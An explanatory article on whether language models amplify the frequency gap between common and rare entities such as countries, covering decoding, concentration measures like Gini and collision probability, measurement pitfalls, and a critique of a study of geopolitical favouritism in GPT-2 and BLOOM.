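# How language models over-produce common entities: the amplification of frequency gaps between training text and generated text

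## What it means for a model to over-produce common entities

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, and neither that writing nor the model's output mentions all countries, people or products equally often. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) had models continue short prompts in eight languages and traced the things named in the resulting sentences to countries, so that Chicago, for example, would count towards the United States. The sentences referred to 246 countries, and about 11.5% of everything they named belonged to the United States.

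An entity is a named thing that text can mention, such as a country, person, scientific paper, product or place. An entity's share is the fraction of all mentions of its kind that go to it. An even spread over 246 countries would give each a share of 0.4%, and the United States had about 28 times that. People and models are not expected to mention all countries equally, so a model over-produces an entity only relative to some other set of shares, called the reference distribution. What over-production means depends largely on which reference is chosen.

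### Why a few entities take most of the mentions

Human writing mentions some entities far more often than others. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. China occurs 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Such a distribution is called long-tailed, with a few entities with large shares in its head and many with small shares in its tail. Smaller collections have the same shape. *KALA* (2022) reports that in NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, more than 20,000 of some 60,000 entities occur exactly once, while CNN occurs about 20,000 times. The articles came from CNN, so the head of a distribution can reflect where a text was published as much as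 what it is about.

Under Zipf's law, the usual description of such data, an entity's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common entity has half the mentions of the first and the tenth has a tenth. If mentions of 246 countries followed the law exactly, the leading country would take about 16% of them and the top ten together nearly half. A share of 11.5% for the leading country is therefore not unusual for human text.

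Zipf's law describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. Part of the explanation is that people write about the places where they live, trade and travel, and the people who publish most online live disproportionately in rich countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) finds some support for this in image captions. In one large English collection, the number of captions that point to a country correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and only weakly with its population (0.32). Captions differ from the prose that language models train on, but that prose probably has a similar bias toward rich countries. Attention is also self-reinforcing, because writers mention what earlier writers have made familiar. A much-cited paper, for example, is easier to find and cite again. The resulting frequencies need not follow any obvious measure of importance.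 In the OLMo 2 text, Chan and colleagues count about three times as many mentions of France as of Brazil, although Brazil has some fifteen times the area and three times the people.

### From training text to probabilities, and from probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many common words are a single token, while rarer names are often split into several. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Uganda", which becomes "U", "g" and "anda". Given the preceding text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words: "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The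 program picks one token, appends it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a name made of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

The model learns these probabilities during pretraining, when it predicts the next token at every position in the training text. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. A model that has had only this training is a base model. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, formally defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a language model as a second distribution that approximates it, perfectly only if the two are identical. If the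 training text stands in for the language, a perfect base model would therefore mention every entity exactly as often as it appears in that text. Real base models are imperfect, and it is not obvious in advance whether their errors favour the head, favour the tail or cancel out.

Most people who use a language model use one that has been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. Developers first continue the next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then take pairs of responses in which someone, usually a person, has marked one as better, and adjust the model to produce the better one. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. By this point, the model is being trained to satisfy raters and checkers rather than to match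 a large body of text. Resnik observes that the raters are far fewer than the people who wrote the training text, and that the standard method penalises a model for straying too far from where it started, so an assistant's probabilities are a compromise between those of the base model and the raters' preferences.

Decoding is the step that turns a model's token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" every time. Plain random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so in this example it picks "all" 44% of the time. Greedy output tends to be generic and repetitive. Plain sampling picks unlikely tokens often enough to derail a passage, because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them and their negligible individual probabilities add up.

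Temperature is the commonest remedy. It is a number T that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the program draws it with probability

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + … + p_n^(1/T))

where n is the size of the vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities in the example become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the procedure turns into greedy decoding. Above 1 the effect reverses: at T = 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely.

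*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed cutting off the tail instead. Its method, top-p sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the example keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, and raises them to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The word "that" can no longer occur. A temperature below 1 and a top-p cut both move probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, so decoding affects how often rare entities appear in generated text.

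### Four distributions under one name

The share of the United States can therefore be measured in four places, and discussions of bias often mix them up.

A model's output can first be compared with the world, but the result depends on what is measured. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its economic output. An 11.5% share of a model's output is nearly three times the country's share of population but less than half its share of the economy. Critics who call a model biased towards the United States in this sense mean that its output misrepresents the world or neglects people who live elsewhere. The charge may be fair, but it doesn't show that the model introduced the misrepresentation, which could already have been in the training text.

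To measure each entity's share of the training text, researchers should count the text actually used in training, including repetitions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes deliberately repeating higher-quality documents and adding instruction data and worked reasoning before the base model is finished. A claim of bias relative to this distribution concerns the model and how people run it. Amplification means the gap between common and rare entities is wider in the output than in the training text. Reproduction means the shares are roughly the same in both, however unequal they are. Over-dispersion means the shares are more even in the output.

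The model's probabilities give a third set of shares. One can measure them by supplying a prompt such as "I live in" and computing the probability of each country's name as the continuation, without generating any text. The generated text gives a fourth set. If the United States has a larger share of that text than the probabilities for the same prompts imply, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the excess comes from decoding, because the model is the same in both cases. Even a model that has learned the shares in its training text perfectly can, at a low temperature, produce text in which common countries have larger shares than they had in training.

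Of these comparisons, only the one between output and training text tests amplification. If the United States had 8% of the country mentions in a model's training text, an output share of 11.5% would point to amplification. If it had 11.5%, the model would have reproduced the imbalance, and if it had 15%, the model would have reduced it. All of these figures are plausible. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of image captions, found American shares between 13.6% and 21.2% in four large collections. In another collection, CC12M, Iceland led with 10.2%, narrowly ahead of the United States, and the paper suggests that quirks in how such collections are assembled may explain rankings of this kind. Captions cannot stand in for a language model's training text, but they vary enough to show that guessing what the training text contains is risky. A single country is also not enough to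 test amplification, which concerns the whole gap between head and tail.

The comparison also has to take context into account. An entity's share of the training text is an average over recipes, court rulings, football reports and software manuals, whereas a model's probabilities always depend on the preceding words. After "I live in", a faithful model should match the shares in passages where people say where they live, which may well differ from the shares in the whole collection. Comparing output with overall counts therefore gives weaker evidence of distortion or fidelity than comparing it with counts from passages with similar contexts.

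Another practical obstacle is that companies that sell access to language models rarely publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count mentions in it. Olmo 3 is an exception, since anyone can inspect the data for every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) identifies the OLMo models and Apertus as families with known training data. For several of these models, the developers have also released versions saved after each stage of post-training. With such a family, a researcher can in principle follow an entity's share from the training text to the base model and then to the finished assistant.

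### Three views

Faisal and Anastasopoulos argue that generation amplifies the bias towards economically and politically powerful countries, so that models favour them more strongly than real writing about the world does. They used recent news for comparison because it could not have been in the training data.

Schwöbel and colleagues view the model as reproducing the frequency gaps in its training text. A country that is rare in that text receives a low probability from the model, and the text is the likely cause. They study the model's probabilities and do not examine decoding.

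More recently, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) claimed that stories written by current assistants repeatedly use names such as Elias, which are unusual in published fiction and web text. If so, an entity can dominate the output without having been among the most common in the training text, and post-training becomes the most likely cause.

These positions conflict less than their summaries suggest, because each compares a different pair of distributions. A model's output can favor common entities more than the news does even when its probabilities match its training text, if that text was itself more lopsided than the news or if decoding added the difference. The remaining disagreements are about whether training alone, before any decoding, makes common entities likelier than the text warrants, and how much decoding adds at the settings people use. It is also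 uncertain how far post-training overrides the base model's tendencies, and so whether findings about base models from 2022 or 2023 apply to current assistants.

We could in principle settle all of that by counting, but not the question of which distribution a model ought to match. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in the OLMo 2 training text would still name France three times as often as Brazil, and people who agree on every measurement may disagree about whether that is a fault.

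## How the imbalance is measured, and where the measures mislead

Researchers compare generated text with training text by listing each entity's share of mentions in both. For countries, each list has about 200 entries. Several measures condense such lists into a few numbers, and the choice of measure can determine whether a study reports amplification.

Five imaginary countries are enough to show how the numbers work. Suppose their shares of the country mentions in a training text are

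A = 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05

and their shares of a model's output, in the same order, are

B = 0.483, 0.247, 0.179, 0.067, 0.025

Sampling from A at a temperature of 0.7 gives B, rounded to three decimal places. In the formulas below, p_i is the reference share of entity i, q_i is its share of the output, and n is the number of entities.

### The measures and a worked example

The share ratio compares one entity at a time:

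r_i = q_i / p_i

The ratios from A to B are 1.21, 0.99, 0.90, 0.67 and 0.50, so the most common country gains about a fifth and the rarest loses half. Schwöbel and colleagues build their measure of erasure on this ratio. The ratio tracks each entity separately, but it is noisy for rare entities, where a few chance mentions can double it.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. The top two countries have 65% of the mentions in A and 73% in B. Faisal and Anastasopoulos use the top-10 share for countries, alongside skewness and a representation score of their own. A top-k share is easy to explain, but it leaves out everything below the top k. The top ten also need to be picked separately for each text. A researcher who picks the ten most common countries in the output and looks up the same ten in the reference will tend to find amplification, because some of them ranked that high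 in the output by chance.

Skewness, the third standardised moment, starts from each share's distance from the mean share, which is 1/n. If m_2 is the average of the squared distances and m_3 the average of the cubed distances, then

skewness = m_3 / m_2^1.5

In A, the mean is 0.20 and the distances from it are 0.20, 0.05, 0, −0.10 and −0.15, so m_2 = 0.015, m_3 = 0.00075 and the skewness is 0.41. The skewness of B is 0.70. SciPy, the software library whose skewness function Faisal and Anastasopoulos cite, offers a small-sample correction that would raise A's skewness to 0.61. For 200 countries, the correction hardly matters.

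The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, adds up the differences between all pairs of entities:

G = (sum of |q_i − q_j| over all pairs) / n

G is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when one entity has everything. The ten differences in A add up to 1.70, so G is 0.34 for A, compared with 0.44 for B.

Shannon entropy runs the other way and is highest for an even spread:

H = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + … + q_n ln q_n)

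Entropy falls from 1.42 in A to 1.28 in B. The maximum for five entities is ln 5, or 1.61. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Many papers use base-2 logarithms instead, which would make A's entropy 2.04 bits.

Collision probability is the chance that two mentions drawn at random name the same entity:

C = q_1² + q_2² + … + q_n²

Ecologists and linguists know it as Simpson's index. It rises from 0.275 in A to 0.331 in B. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of entities, meaning the number of equally common ones that would collide just as often. A has 3.6 effective countries and B has 3.0. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by that of the target:

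R = C(output) / C(reference)

Here R is 0.331/0.275, or 1.20. A value above 1 means the output is too concentrated, and a value below 1 means it is too dispersed. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 against the answers of real respondents. On programming problems, the same four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

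The simplest measure is the number of distinct entities, which is five in both A and B. The table gives the values for A, B, and a flatter set of shares, D (0.30, 0.225, 0.20, 0.15, 0.125).

| Measure | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 share | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.525 |
| Skewness | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| Distinct entities | 5 | 5 | 5 |
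| Collision probability | 0.275 | 0.331 | 0.219 |
| Collision ratio against A | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

### Why skewness does not measure concentration

D is much more even than A. Its Gini coefficient is half as large, and a model that turned A into D would be over-dispersed. Yet A and D have the same skewness. Each share in D lies halfway between the corresponding share in A and the even share of 0.20. Halving every distance from the mean divides both m_3 and m_2^1.5 by eight, so their ratio stays the same. Any other blend of A with an even spread also has the same skewness. A mixture of 99% even spread and 1% A is almost flat, but its skewness is still 0.41.

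Skewness can also be zero when shares are unequal. The shares 0.38, 0.29, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.02 are slightly more unequal than A, with a Gini coefficient of 0.36, but their skewness is zero because they lie symmetrically around their mean. When all shares are equal, a measure of concentration should naturally be zero, but SciPy returns no number for skewness.

Skewness measures asymmetry, that is, whether a few values are far above the mean while many are slightly below it. Long-tailed data usually have that shape, and a more concentrated text is often more skewed too, as B is. A difference in skewness is therefore weak evidence of amplification at best, so the top-10 shares in Faisal and Anastasopoulos's study deserve more weight than the skewness values.

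### How valid measures can disagree

The other measures do respond to concentration, but to different parts of the distribution. Take two texts that mention five countries as follows:

X = 0.50, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125

Y = 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0

X has the larger leading share and the higher collision probability (0.3125 against 0.30), so it is more concentrated by these measures. But Y has the higher Gini coefficient (0.40 against 0.30) and the lower entropy (1.28 against 1.39), so it is more concentrated by those. Y also includes only four of the five countries. The collision probability squares each share, so it depends mostly on the largest ones, while entropy and the Gini coefficient give more weight to the smaller ones.

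Comparing running totals of each text's shares, added from largest to smallest, shows whether the choice of measure matters. B's totals (0.48, 0.73, 0.91, 0.98, 1) are at least as high as A's (0.40, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95, 1) at every rank. When this is true of two texts, the top-k share, the Gini coefficient, entropy and collision probability can't rank them in opposite orders. X's running total starts above Y's and then drops below it, so which text counts as more concentrated depends on the measure. Economists plot the same information as a Lorenz curve, adding up from the smallest share instead.

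These measures also disagree on real data. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compares 173 students' word associations and sentence completions about five American cities with comparable sets of answers from six models, run in twelve combinations of model and settings. It applies the same formulas to words rather than entities. On normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum for the number of distinct words used, the students ranked first in both sentence tasks and second in word association. On collision probability they were average. Entropy alone would therefore suggest that models are less diverse than people, a difference that collision probability does not clearly show.

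The students' high entropy may come partly from the length of their answers, which were among the shortest. Most words in a short text occur only once, which raises normalised entropy. Normalisation is also flawed because a text that names only three countries, each equally often, gets a perfect 1, while A, which names five, gets 0.88. France and Albinsson report several measures because each depends on text length in a different way.

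In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026), the measures differ mainly in how much they change. Ishihara trained a model on about 20 million reading sessions from a Japanese news site and had it suggest the next article after each of 193,815 titles. The articles that readers most often opened next had 101,026 distinct titles, while the model produced 20,689. Entropy fell from 9.15 to 7.17, but a Gini-based measure rose only from 0.900 to 0.907.

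When Ishihara retrained the model on a far smaller set of sessions in which no target title occurred twice, the number of distinct titles nearly doubled and the Gini-based value fell to 0.890, both of which indicate more diverse output. But the titles also became more similar in meaning, with a similarity measure rising from 0.34 to 0.47. None of the measures in the table can detect this, because they count France and Belgium as no more alike than France and Fiji.

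### Small samples and entities with no mentions

Training text contains millions of mentions of a common country, whereas a study of model output may have only a few hundred mentions in total. This difference in sample size alone can look like amplification. Suppose a model reproduces A perfectly and a researcher counts 20 mentions. By chance, some countries will be too common in the sample and others too rare, and squaring the observed shares turns this scatter into extra collisions. The average result is C + (1 − C)/20, or 0.311 instead of 0.275, so the researcher would report a collision ratio of 1.13 for a model with no distortion. Measured entropy would also make the output look too concentrated, because it comes out about 0.1 too low.

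For collisions there is an exact remedy, which is to count only pairs of different mentions. If entity i has m_i mentions out of M, the estimate is

C = (sum of m_i(m_i − 1)) / (M(M − 1))

Its average over many samples equals the true value, whatever the sample size. Skobelev and colleagues use it for the survey respondents and evaluate only questions that at least 60 people in a demographic group answered. Yule's K, an old measure of vocabulary that France and Albinsson also report, is nearly the same quantity multiplied by 10,000. Entropy and the number of distinct entities have no equally simple correction, so for them it is safer to draw many random samples from the reference, each as large as the output, and compare the output with those samples.

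The formula assumes that mentions are independent, but in running text they are not. A story set in France may name France twenty times. Counting each entity once per generated text avoids most of the problem.

Rare entities also go missing by chance. A country with 5% of the mentions is absent from 36% of samples of 20, and one with 0.1% is absent from 37% of samples of 1,000. Absence from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a model neglects a country.

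Researchers must also decide whether to include entities with no mentions in the list. This choice doesn't affect entropy or collision probability, because a zero adds nothing to either sum, but it does affect the Gini coefficient and skewness. Adding five countries with no mentions to A raises its Gini coefficient from 0.34 to 0.67 and its skewness from 0.41 to 1.13, even though the text is the same.

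Leaving out the zeros can even reverse a finding. Suppose a model never mentions the two rarest countries and gives the other three shares of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Over the three countries it mentions, the Gini coefficient is 0.07, so the output looks far more equal than A. Over all five it is 0.44, more unequal than A. Leaving out zeros may also explain why Ishihara's value barely moves. If that value is an ordinary Gini coefficient over the titles that occur in each list, adding some 80,000 unused titles to the model's list, to make it as long as the readers' list, would raise the model's value from 0.907 to about 0.98.

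### Alternative names and linking errors

Before a computer can count mentions of an entity, it has to find them, and the easiest method is to search for names. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens on which two OLMo models trained. They took alternative names from Wikidata, a public database of entities. One of its names for the United States is "us", which would match every use of the pronoun in a search that ignores capitals. They therefore had GPT-4.1 discard names that commonly refer to anything else. This prevents such overcounts but undercounts entities whose everyday names are ambiguous.

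A search for "France" also misses "French". *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) recommends a lookup list that maps adjectives such as "Russian" and "Congolese" to place names, although "Congolese" could refer to either of two countries. Even an exact match can be wrong. *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems* (2023) notes that in one test collection with many sports reports, "France" often means the national team. Whether the team should count towards the country depends on the question, but the rule has to be the same for the training text and the generated text.

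Entity linking is meant to solve these problems by using context to match each mention to a database entry. Faisal and Anastasopoulos used the method of *Dataset Geography* (2021), which finds the named entities in a text, links them to Wikidata and looks up the country of each. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) used the same method with the linker mGENRE.

Entity linkers make more mistakes on rare entities. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested linkers on texts in five Asian languages. One of them, mGENRE, found the right entry for 72.9% of mentions overall, but for only 42.6% of those whose Wikipedia pages were among the least-viewed 5%. The best new system reached 87.9% and 57.5%. These figures overstate the harm to a count of countries, since a wrong entry from the right country doesn't change the count. Some of the errors are also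 just variant names. Accepting any title that redirects to the correct article raised the accuracy of one earlier system from 80.1% to 84.6%.

The effect of linking errors on measured concentration depends mostly on which entities receive the misdirected mentions. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) found that when two entities share a name, linkers tend to choose the more common one, but that they have little trouble with rare entities whose names are unique. Such a linker might assign mentions of the country of Georgia to the American state, and so to the United States, which moves them from the tail of the distribution to the head.

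Suppose a linker moves 30% of the mentions of the two rarest countries to the leading one. The measured collision probability for A rises from 0.275 to 0.307. If a researcher runs the linker on the output but takes the training shares from a clean count, a perfectly faithful model will appear to have a ratio of 1.12. Running the linker on both texts removes this false amplification, but it also makes real amplification look smaller than it is. The ratio between B and A comes out as 1.16 instead of 1.20.

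A single correction factor can't fix the counts either, because matching accuracy varies by country. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (2024) tested three tools that assign social media users to countries from the locations they enter. It scored them by F1, which combines missed and false matches into one number up to 1. The tool that was most accurate in most countries scored 0.93 for India, 0.84 for the United States, 0.59 for Kuwait and 0.53 for Singapore. These differences don't follow a simple divide between common and rare countries, or between rich and poor ones. Faisal and Anastasopoulos themselves list Wikidata's skew towards Western countries as a limitation.

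### What a sound comparison needs

The reference has to be a fair sample of whatever it represents. Faisal and Anastasopoulos collected 100 news sentences about each country in their study, repeating sentences where they had too few. This quota probably makes news coverage look more even across countries than it is, which would make the model look more lopsided by comparison.

When training data is closed, researchers often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how frequently an entity appears in it. Page views are a poor guide for rarely mentioned entities, where amplification should do the most damage. Across all the entities that Mozafari and colleagues counted, the rank correlation between page views and mentions in the training text averaged 0.76 over the five entity types. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, it averaged 0.10. Some drop is inevitable within such a narrow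 range, and the average was only 0.41 among the 200 most-mentioned.

Skobelev and colleagues compare responses to the same prompt, because pooling different prompts can hide concentration. A model that always answers "France" to one question and "Japan" to another has a collision probability of 1 on each, but only 0.5 when a researcher pools equal numbers of answers to both.

A perfect concentration score doesn't show which entities are in the head. If a model reversed A, so that the rarest country had 40% of the mentions and the most common had 5%, every value in A's column of the table would stay the same and R would be exactly 1. A summary number should therefore be reported with the individual share ratios. Under amplification, these should be above 1 in the head and fall steadily towards the tail. One test is to plot the logarithm of each output share against the logarithm of the training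 share. A slope of 1 means reproduction, and a steeper one means amplification. For A and B the slope is 1.43, while reversing A gives a downward trend.

Finally, researchers can test their method by treating a second sample of human text as if a model had written it. If the two human samples come from the same source, any measured gap between them is error, and a model's gap has to be clearly larger to count as evidence.

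## The view that generation amplifies the gap: the country study

Faisal and Anastasopoulos worry about models that favour powerful countries. Someone in Peru who asks such a model for Spanish sentences, to use as data for a local application, may get sentences that have little to do with Peru. They call this geopolitical favouritism and define it as the over-amplification of certain countries, such as those with a large economy, political stability or military strength. In their paper, which first appeared in December 2022 and came out at a workshop a year later, they argue that language models have learned the map of the world quite well, but that favouritism almost always overshadows this knowledge when the models generate text.

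### How the study worked

The researchers first gathered recent news through Google News. They made 21 collections from the press of different places, such as American news in English and Bangladeshi news in Bengali, and ten more by translating or altering the American one. For each country in a collection, they aimed for 100 sentences that mention it and 300 that do not. The paper lists 69 countries in all. The researchers used the sentences first to find the parts of each model that respond to a country, and later as the reference distribution for the model's output.

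A language model consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons, each of which produces a number for every token. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-trained Language Models*, devised a way to find the units that respond to a particular concept, which they call expert units. To find the expert units for India, one runs the 400 sentences through the model and, for each unit, ranks the sentences by the unit's highest output in each. If a unit detects India, the 100 sentences about India should rank near the top.

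Average precision measures how close a unit comes to perfectly detecting sentences about India. To calculate it, one goes down the ranking of sentences, stops at each one about India, notes what fraction of the sentences so far were about India, and averages these fractions. A perfect detector scores 1. A unit that responds at random scores about 0.25, because a quarter of the sentences are about India. Faisal and Anastasopoulos kept the best-scoring units in each layer, for example the top 10 or the top 50.

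The method then forces these units on. At every step of generation, the program overwrites the output of each expert unit m with its average over the N sentences that mention the country:

z_m = (z_m,1 + z_m,2 + … + z_m,N) / N

The model continues as if the text had mentioned India, whether or not it did. Suau and colleagues demonstrate this on a large version of GPT-2 with the opening "Once upon a time" and the concept of a bird. The continuation mentions house sparrows when 60 of the model's 414,720 units are forced on, and just repeats the word "bird" when 200 are. Setting the units to zero did not reliably remove a concept, so the method can add India to a text but can't show what a model would write if it had no bias towards the United States.

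Faisal and Anastasopoulos forced the units for one country to activate while naming another country in the prompt. They picked five prompts at random from six templates in each language, such as "In <country>," and "<country> is known for". A run might activate the units for China and ask the model to continue "In USA". The model could then write about China, the United States, a neighbour of either, or some third country that it tends to mention anyway.

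For each combination of forced country, template and prompted country, the researchers kept the five sentences with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of a sentence's tokens, so a low value means the model assigns those tokens high probability on average. Each setting produced 112,225 sentences (67 forced countries × 5 templates × 67 prompted countries × 5 sentences).

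GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, generated text in English only, while BLOOM-560m, the smallest version of an open multilingual model, generated text in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian. The researchers also looked for expert units in a third model, mGPT, but did not analyse its text. They then used entity linking to match each entity named in the sentences to a country.

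### What the study found

The claim that models encode geography is based on their expert units. For each pair of countries, Faisal and Anastasopoulos computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of units, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They linked similar countries into a network and compared it with real borders. Latin American, African and European countries formed fairly clear groups, as did India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. When the units came from English news, about half the countries in each model's network were connected to real neighbours within two steps. The match was less than half as good for Russian, Greek and Korean.

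The generated text looked different. The table ranks the countries that had the most mentions in the news collections and in each model's output.

| Rank | News | GPT-2 (English) | BLOOM (eight languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | France |
| 3 | France | China | India |
| 4 | China | India | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Ukraine | France | China |
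| 6 | Russia | Canada | Russia |
| 7 | Germany | Russia | Japan |
| 8 | Spain | Australia | South Korea |
| 9 | Australia | Japan | Germany |
| 10 | Japan | Israel | Spain |

Every country in the models' lists was among the top 16 in an online ranking of the world's most powerful countries. In all eight languages, the top ten had a larger share of mentions in the generated text than in the news. Skewness, which is weaker evidence, was also higher in every language except Korean.

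The difference between the networks and the generated text can't show that favouritism arises during generation. Jaccard similarity measures which countries resemble each other inside the model, not how likely the model is to mention them. The best-connected countries in the networks included Serbia, Sweden and Hungary, which would not be expected to be the most mentioned. A model can learn both that Peru is near Bolivia and that its training text mentions the United States far more often than either, so it may already have had the preference before generating any text. To locate the cause in generation, the researchers would have had to compare the text with the model's probabilities for the same prompts.

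The link with power is equally hard to interpret. People also write most about powerful countries, so a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would produce a similar list. BLOOM's list also reflects the choice of languages. India and South Korea probably rank so high because two of the eight languages, Hindi and Bengali, have many speakers in India and a third is Korean. Faisal and Anastasopoulos note that the country where a news collection originated stands out in the matching output, alongside the usual powerful countries.

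### The representation score

To compare the influences on the text, the study uses a representation score. Let T(c, p) be the three countries with the most mentions in the text generated with country c forced on and country p in the prompt. The score for a type of country x is

RS(x) = sum of |T(c, p) ∩ A_x| over all pairs (c, p)

where the vertical bars stand for the number of countries in the overlap. The set A_x contains only p when the score is for the prompted country and only c when it is for the forced country. For the top countries, it contains the ten with the most mentions overall. With 67 forced and 67 prompted countries, the sum has 4,489 terms.

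Suppose Argentina's units are forced on while the model continues prompts about Colombia, and the generated text mentions Colombia, the United States and Spain most. Colombia, the prompted country, gets one point, and Argentina, the forced country, gets none. The top countries as a group get two points, because the United States and Spain are both in BLOOM's top ten.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos found that top countries had the highest score in every language. The prompted country usually came second, and the forced country had a comparatively strong influence in Hindi.

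Much of that lead comes from how the score is counted, because the top countries have ten chances to match and the prompted country has one. If the three countries in T were a random draw from the 67, the top countries would average 3 × 10/67, or 0.45 matches per pair, and the prompted country 3 × 1/67, or 0.045. Over all pairs, the expected scores would be 2,010 and 201. Counting each pair at most once doesn't remove the advantage, because a random draw contains at least one of the ten top countries 39% of the time and the prompted country 4.5% of the time.

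Even a model that always followed its prompt could fail this test. If the prompted country appeared in T for every pair, it would score the maximum of 4,489. If two top countries took the other two places every time, they would together score at least 8,978. The top ten are also, by definition, the countries that the text mentions most, so their high score partly reflects how they were picked.

Dividing each score by its value under a random draw would make the comparison fairer. Without this correction, the most useful comparison is between the prompted and the forced country, since each has one chance to match. The prompted country usually scores higher, which suggests that naming a country influences the text more than forcing on its units does.

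### What a comparison with news can show

The case for amplification therefore rests on the top-10 shares being larger in the generated text than in the news, so it depends on whether the news is a suitable reference. The models had not trained on these news sentences. This helps when finding expert units, because a unit might otherwise respond to a sentence only because the model had memorised it, but it is a drawback when measuring amplification, which is defined relative to the training text.

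The gap between GPT-2's output and the news collections may also be partly due to events after the model's training text was collected. Ukraine ranks fifth in the news collections, which date from around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but is in neither model's top ten. According to the Wikipedia article *GPT 2*, OpenAI built the training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to before December 2017, so it could not have covered the invasion.

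The paper also leaves unclear whether the researchers picked the top ten countries separately for the news and for the models' output. If they used the models' lists for both, the top-10 share of the news would leave out mentions of Ukraine and so be too low.

For BLOOM, a better reference existed in the model's training collection, ROOTS. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes ROOTS as a combination of 498 datasets, with 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Counting country mentions in the Arabic, Bengali or French part of ROOTS would have taken a lot of work, but it would have tested amplification directly.

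Faisal and Anastasopoulos anticipated the objection. In an appendix, they agree that a model trained on web text need not write like a newspaper, so its distribution of entities will differ. They say their aim is to find out whether the distribution the model has learned is skewed and whether it resembles the real world, and that news may be the closest available source when resources are limited. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about how the model's output compares with the world. If a model mentions powerful countries more than the news does, people who want text about Peru have a problem, whatever the cause. But it does not defend the claim that generation amplifies gaps already present in the training text.

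### How the design shapes the shares

Several features of the study's design also affect the measured shares, as described below. Nobody appears to have rerun the study without these features, so the size of their effects is unknown.

The quota of 100 sentences per country only partly evens out how often each country is mentioned in the news, because a sentence about Latvia may also mention Russia or the United States. Spain, for example, isn't on the paper's list of 69 countries but still ranks eighth in the news.

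The generated text also has a quota, because the prompts named each of the 67 countries equally often. This makes the spread of countries in the output more even, and so makes amplification harder to detect. Which quota has the stronger effect depends on how many other places a typical sentence mentions.

Suppose that ten countries have 60% of the mentions in ordinary writing and that a model has learned this perfectly. If all 67 countries had equal shares, the same ten would have 15%. Suppose also that half the mentions in the news sentences are of the country for which the researchers collected the sentence, and that the rest follow the ordinary pattern. The top ten then have about 37% of the mentions. If only a third of the mentions in the generated text are of the prompted country, the top ten have 45% there. The comparison would show amplification even though the model has none. If the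 two fractions were swapped, it would show the model reducing the imbalance. The larger top-10 shares are therefore hard to interpret without knowing these fractions.

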